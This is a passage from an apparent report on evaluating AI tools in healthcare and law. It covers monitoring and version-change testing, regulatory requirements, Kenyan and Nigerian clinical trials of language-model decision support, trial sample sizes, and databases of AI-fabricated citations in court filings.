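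Audits alone detect problems slowly. Suppose the clinic investigates whenever the pharmacist's daily checks find 13 or more wrong answers in a quarter, instead of the usual seven or eight. It will have a false alarm in about 4% of quarters and will notice a doubling of the error rate only about 73% of the time. Running a fixed set of test cases every night would catch a sudden fault much sooner. Comparing a few patients' doses in the store with the chart each morning would show if the store had stopped updating.

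### When the model or prompt changes

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt and layer. In *DolphinBench*, adding the memory product Mem0 to the agent Hermes raised its success rate from 65.7% to 70.7% with GPT-5.6-Luna, and from 26.5% to 47.8% with the weaker MiniMax M3. Another product, Supermemory, lowered the rate with both models. A third, Honcho, did best with Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. Mishra and Mishra found that success on changed facts with vector search ranged from 30% to 95% across models and kinds of work.

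Changes inside the layer matter just as much. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written extraction rules with a language model, the success rate on IT tasks that required several facts fell from 100% to 40% because the model missed facts that the rules had caught.

The clinic should therefore specify the exact model version where the developer allows it, because a general name such as "latest" can start pointing to a new model overnight. Before any change, it should rerun its test set and compare the old and new versions case by case. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided form of McNemar's test for this comparison. If the versions disagree on 20 cases and the old one was right in 15, a split at least that unfavourable would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the new version is as safe, especially with few test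 cases.

The clinic should also rerun the version without the layer. A stronger model with a longer context may no longer need the layer, which would then add errors and bring little benefit.

### What regulators and professional bodies require

The main rules in medicine and law require oversight, records and competence, but they don't specify a sample size or require a comparison with the layer switched off.

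The EU's AI Act places most testing duties on the provider of a high-risk system, which must manage risks, document accuracy and design the system to keep logs. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, so a clinic that adds its own memory layer should get legal advice first. A prescribing assistant is generally high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A law firm's internal research tool usually isn't high-risk, although similar tools for judges are.

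The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An operator should check the current consolidated text before relying on the delay.

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration can approve in advance a plan that describes future changes to an AI product it regulates and how the manufacturer will test them. England's DCB0160 standard requires health organisations that deploy software to assess the clinical risks of new or modified systems and document the case for their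 safety, so a change to the assistant can require a new assessment.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer should check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set of contracts and found it accurate may not have to read every contract it later summarises. The opinion is advisory, and state bars and courts set the binding rules.

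## What studies in live use have found

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model tool called AI Consult in several of the stages described above, including a randomised trial with real patients. The tool checks the work of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

### How AI Consult works

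An early version gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Since January 2025, the tool has run automatically. When a clinician fills in part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on, the record system sends GPT-4o the visit's notes so far, a summary of the relevant guidelines and some facts about Penda's clinics. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged.

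Penda first considered checking a visit only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. After launch, so many clinicians used the tool at once that its replies came too late. Engineers reworked the software until the average reply took less than three seconds.

### Fewer errors in the records

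Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates in the table are calculated from the study's relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

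| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

These results cover March and April. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool initially left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues for whom the tool ran silently in the background. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to about 20%. Penda was also still improving the software during the first month,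 so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement scores between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Such random disagreement usually hides a real difference instead of creating one. A more serious limitation is that the physicians saw only the written record. If the tool prompted clinicians to write more down, the clinicians' ratings could improve even if the care stayed the same.

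The study also measured how well a model checks people's work in live use. When the tool's last verdict on treatment was red, physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. The colours were similarly informative about diagnosis, but not about the choice of tests, where error rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green. Errors were therefore less likely under a green light but still common, although some of them may be matters of opinion.

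### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began the trial four days after the first study ended. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the analysis. They published the trial in Nature Medicine in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

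The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool.

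| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | Rated on a scale | Rated on a scale | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | Rated on a scale | Rated on a scale | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

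In the first row, treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, yet the odds ratio favours the tool. These results can differ because the odds ratio adjusts for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. If failures are more common at such a clinic whether or not the clinician has the tool, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is.

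Neither comparison shows a statistically significant difference. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio includes a reduction of almost half in the odds of failure, so the trial doesn't establish that the tool has no effect.

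The safety results were reassuring but limited. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths) to the tool. Physicians who reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts rated 91.8% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Even with no serious harm attributed to the tool in about 4,700 patients, the true rate could be as high as roughly 1 in 1,600, by the rule of three.

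The trial tested AI Consult, a model that checks clinicians' work inside a record system. Both groups used the same record system and only one had AI Consult switched on, so the trial can't show what a memory store would add. It also doesn't isolate the value of reference documents, because the model always had its instructions about Kenyan guidelines. In the invented clinic, programs and people check the model's drafts instead. Penda's results are therefore only indirect evidence for the layers such a clinic would add.

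### Why better decisions may not have changed outcomes

Most patients in primary care recover even if their treatment isn't ideal. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or infection, and 98% of all patients had no treatment failure. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, so most of those errors can't have led to a failure within two weeks.

This limits how much improvement anyone should expect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the errors the tool prevented were as dangerous as the rest, a 13% reduction in errors would cut treatment failures by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The reduction would be smaller if some failures have other causes, such as patients not taking their medicine. It could be larger if the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors, as the red alerts are meant to do.

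Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Better treatment of high blood pressure, for instance, prevents strokes years later. But the trial found no improvement in the diagnosis of high blood pressure either. Clinicians newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it, a difference that wasn't significant. Among the patients with a fever whose prescriptions the researchers examined, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The records improved more clearly than these decisions did.

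Clinicians also often disregarded good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. In the 1,000 cases with red alerts, they followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewing physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

The control group may have performed unusually well. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they learned. Some in the control group may have used the tool in the earlier study. During that study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

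### When a physician sees the same patient

A trial in Nigeria suggests another explanation, that a better record doesn't always mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each health worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

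The study included 660 patients. Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of them after the feedback and reported that the model had improved care in 95% of cases. The physicians, however, saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which wasn't significant. The share of plans with a missing medication fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

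Academic physicians who saw only the written notes were much more favourable. They reviewed 59 cases, mostly those where the on-site physician had found serious problems or a large difference between the two plans.

| Who judged the same 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 63% | −15.8 points |
| On-site physicians, who had examined the patients | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |

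With so few patients, the margins of error of these two estimates overlap. The academic physicians may also have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term value of treating it. But the on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have had good reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work.

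Laboratory tests gave a more objective measure. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and one test of each kind was positive. It also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised making sure the malaria test was positive before treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

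The health workers were only slightly better than chance at screening out the model's bad advice. Of the changes the model suggested, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's, compared with 58% of the changes the health workers adopted. The model may also have lacked information, because it received only what the health worker had recorded. When the researchers gave it the physician's description of the patient instead, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan further from the physician's.

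These results make the improved records at Penda less convincing as evidence of better care. But the two settings differ, since the Nigerian health workers knew that their plans wouldn't affect the patient, while Penda's clinicians were making real decisions and had months to get used to the tool. An operator that relies on reviews of written records could check those reviews by having a second professional examine a small sample of the same patients.

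### How many patients a trial needs

The Penda trial could reliably detect only a large effect. Its designers planned for a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with an 80% chance of success, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number of patients a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it is meant to detect, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. A study needs still more patients when they share clinicians, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. For example, 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients who each have a different clinician. The Penda researchers multiplied the number by 1.5 to allow for this.

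| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The effect in the last row is close to what the earlier error rates would suggest, and detecting it would take about 220,000 patients in total. Penda couldn't reach that number just by running the trial for longer. The factor of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per clinician and rises as each clinician sees more. On the same assumptions, even an unlimited number of patients treated by the same 103 clinicians would provide no more information than about 18,000 independent patients. A trial with 90 patients per clinician would need about 2,400 clinicians. Clinicians could instead alternate between working with and without the tool, but they would carry over what they had learned.

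Errors are much easier to study because they are common. Detecting the fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49% takes only about 750 rated visits per group, before adjusting for clustering. This is a good reason to measure errors first, as long as those errors matter to patients. For example, a clinic could count confirmed prescriptions of a drug to which the patient is allergic, which a reviewer can verify more objectively than the overall quality of a treatment plan.

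Banks and customer service teams can often measure outcomes that are common and appear quickly. Suppose 15% of a bank's customers contact it again within a week about the same problem. To test whether a memory layer lowers this to 13.5%, the bank would need about 8,500 customers per group. It could also turn the layer on or off at random for each customer while using the same model for everyone. This would isolate the effect of memory, which neither the Kenyan studies nor the Nigerian one did.

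### Fabricated citations in court

In law, the best-documented evidence from live use concerns failures. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-generated errors. It contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A British list by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

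The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The database had 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, and the latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more cases. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. AI use probably grew over the same period, which supports this explanation. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More careful checking by lawyers could also have contributed to the decline.

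The count can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the count misses unnoticed errors. Subtler errors are more likely to escape notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law.

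Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors. The table adds a way to catch each kind of error.

| Error | Share | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | A program that looks up the citation |
| The case exists but the filing misrepresents it | 26% | Someone who reads the case |
| The quotation is false | 20% | A program that searches the decision for the quoted words |

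Simple programs could therefore have flagged almost three-quarters of these errors before anyone filed them. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that offers one such program. The program checks citations against more than 18 million in its database. A lawyer still has to look up anything it flags, because a real case may be missing from the database. The program also can't detect whether a higher court has overturned a real case.

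AI errors typically reach courts because someone files a draft without checking it. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the law firms and offices involved, 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Many of the lawyers hadn't known that AI tools can invent cases, and Pfefferkorn also points to heavy workloads and too little support staff. Small firms are common in the United States, so the 90% figure doesn't show that their lawyers make such mistakes more often than others.

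Only 34 of the 114 cases named the tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. In a more recent entry in Charlotin's database, a New York lawyer's filing cited seven invented cases, and LexisNexis is listed as the tool. Legal research products can be involved in such failures too, as the laboratory tests suggest. The numbers can't be used to rank the products, because they don't show how many lawyers used each one.

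Courts have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court said the draft should never have reached the public record. In October 2026, an appeals court removed the judge from the case. An approval step in the filing software, like the one that holds back the clinic's prescriptions, could have stopped an unapproved draft, but only a proper check would have found the false citations.

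### Law students with and without retrieval

A controlled experiment offers better evidence on whether retrieval prevents such errors, although it didn't involve real clients. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had law students complete six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work overall and significantly raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%.

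LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes an experiment with 127 participants, in which students who used Vincent AI had about as many invented or misrepresented sources in their work as students without AI, while those who used o1-preview had more. This is consistent with the idea that retrieval helps, but the tools also differed in other ways. Vincent AI had its own software and legal database, and o1-preview reasoned at greater length, which improved the depth of the students' analysis. To measure what retrieval contributes, the researchers would have needed a group that used Vincent AI with its search switched off. Both products date from 2024, so the experiment is also weak evidence of how often current models invent cases.
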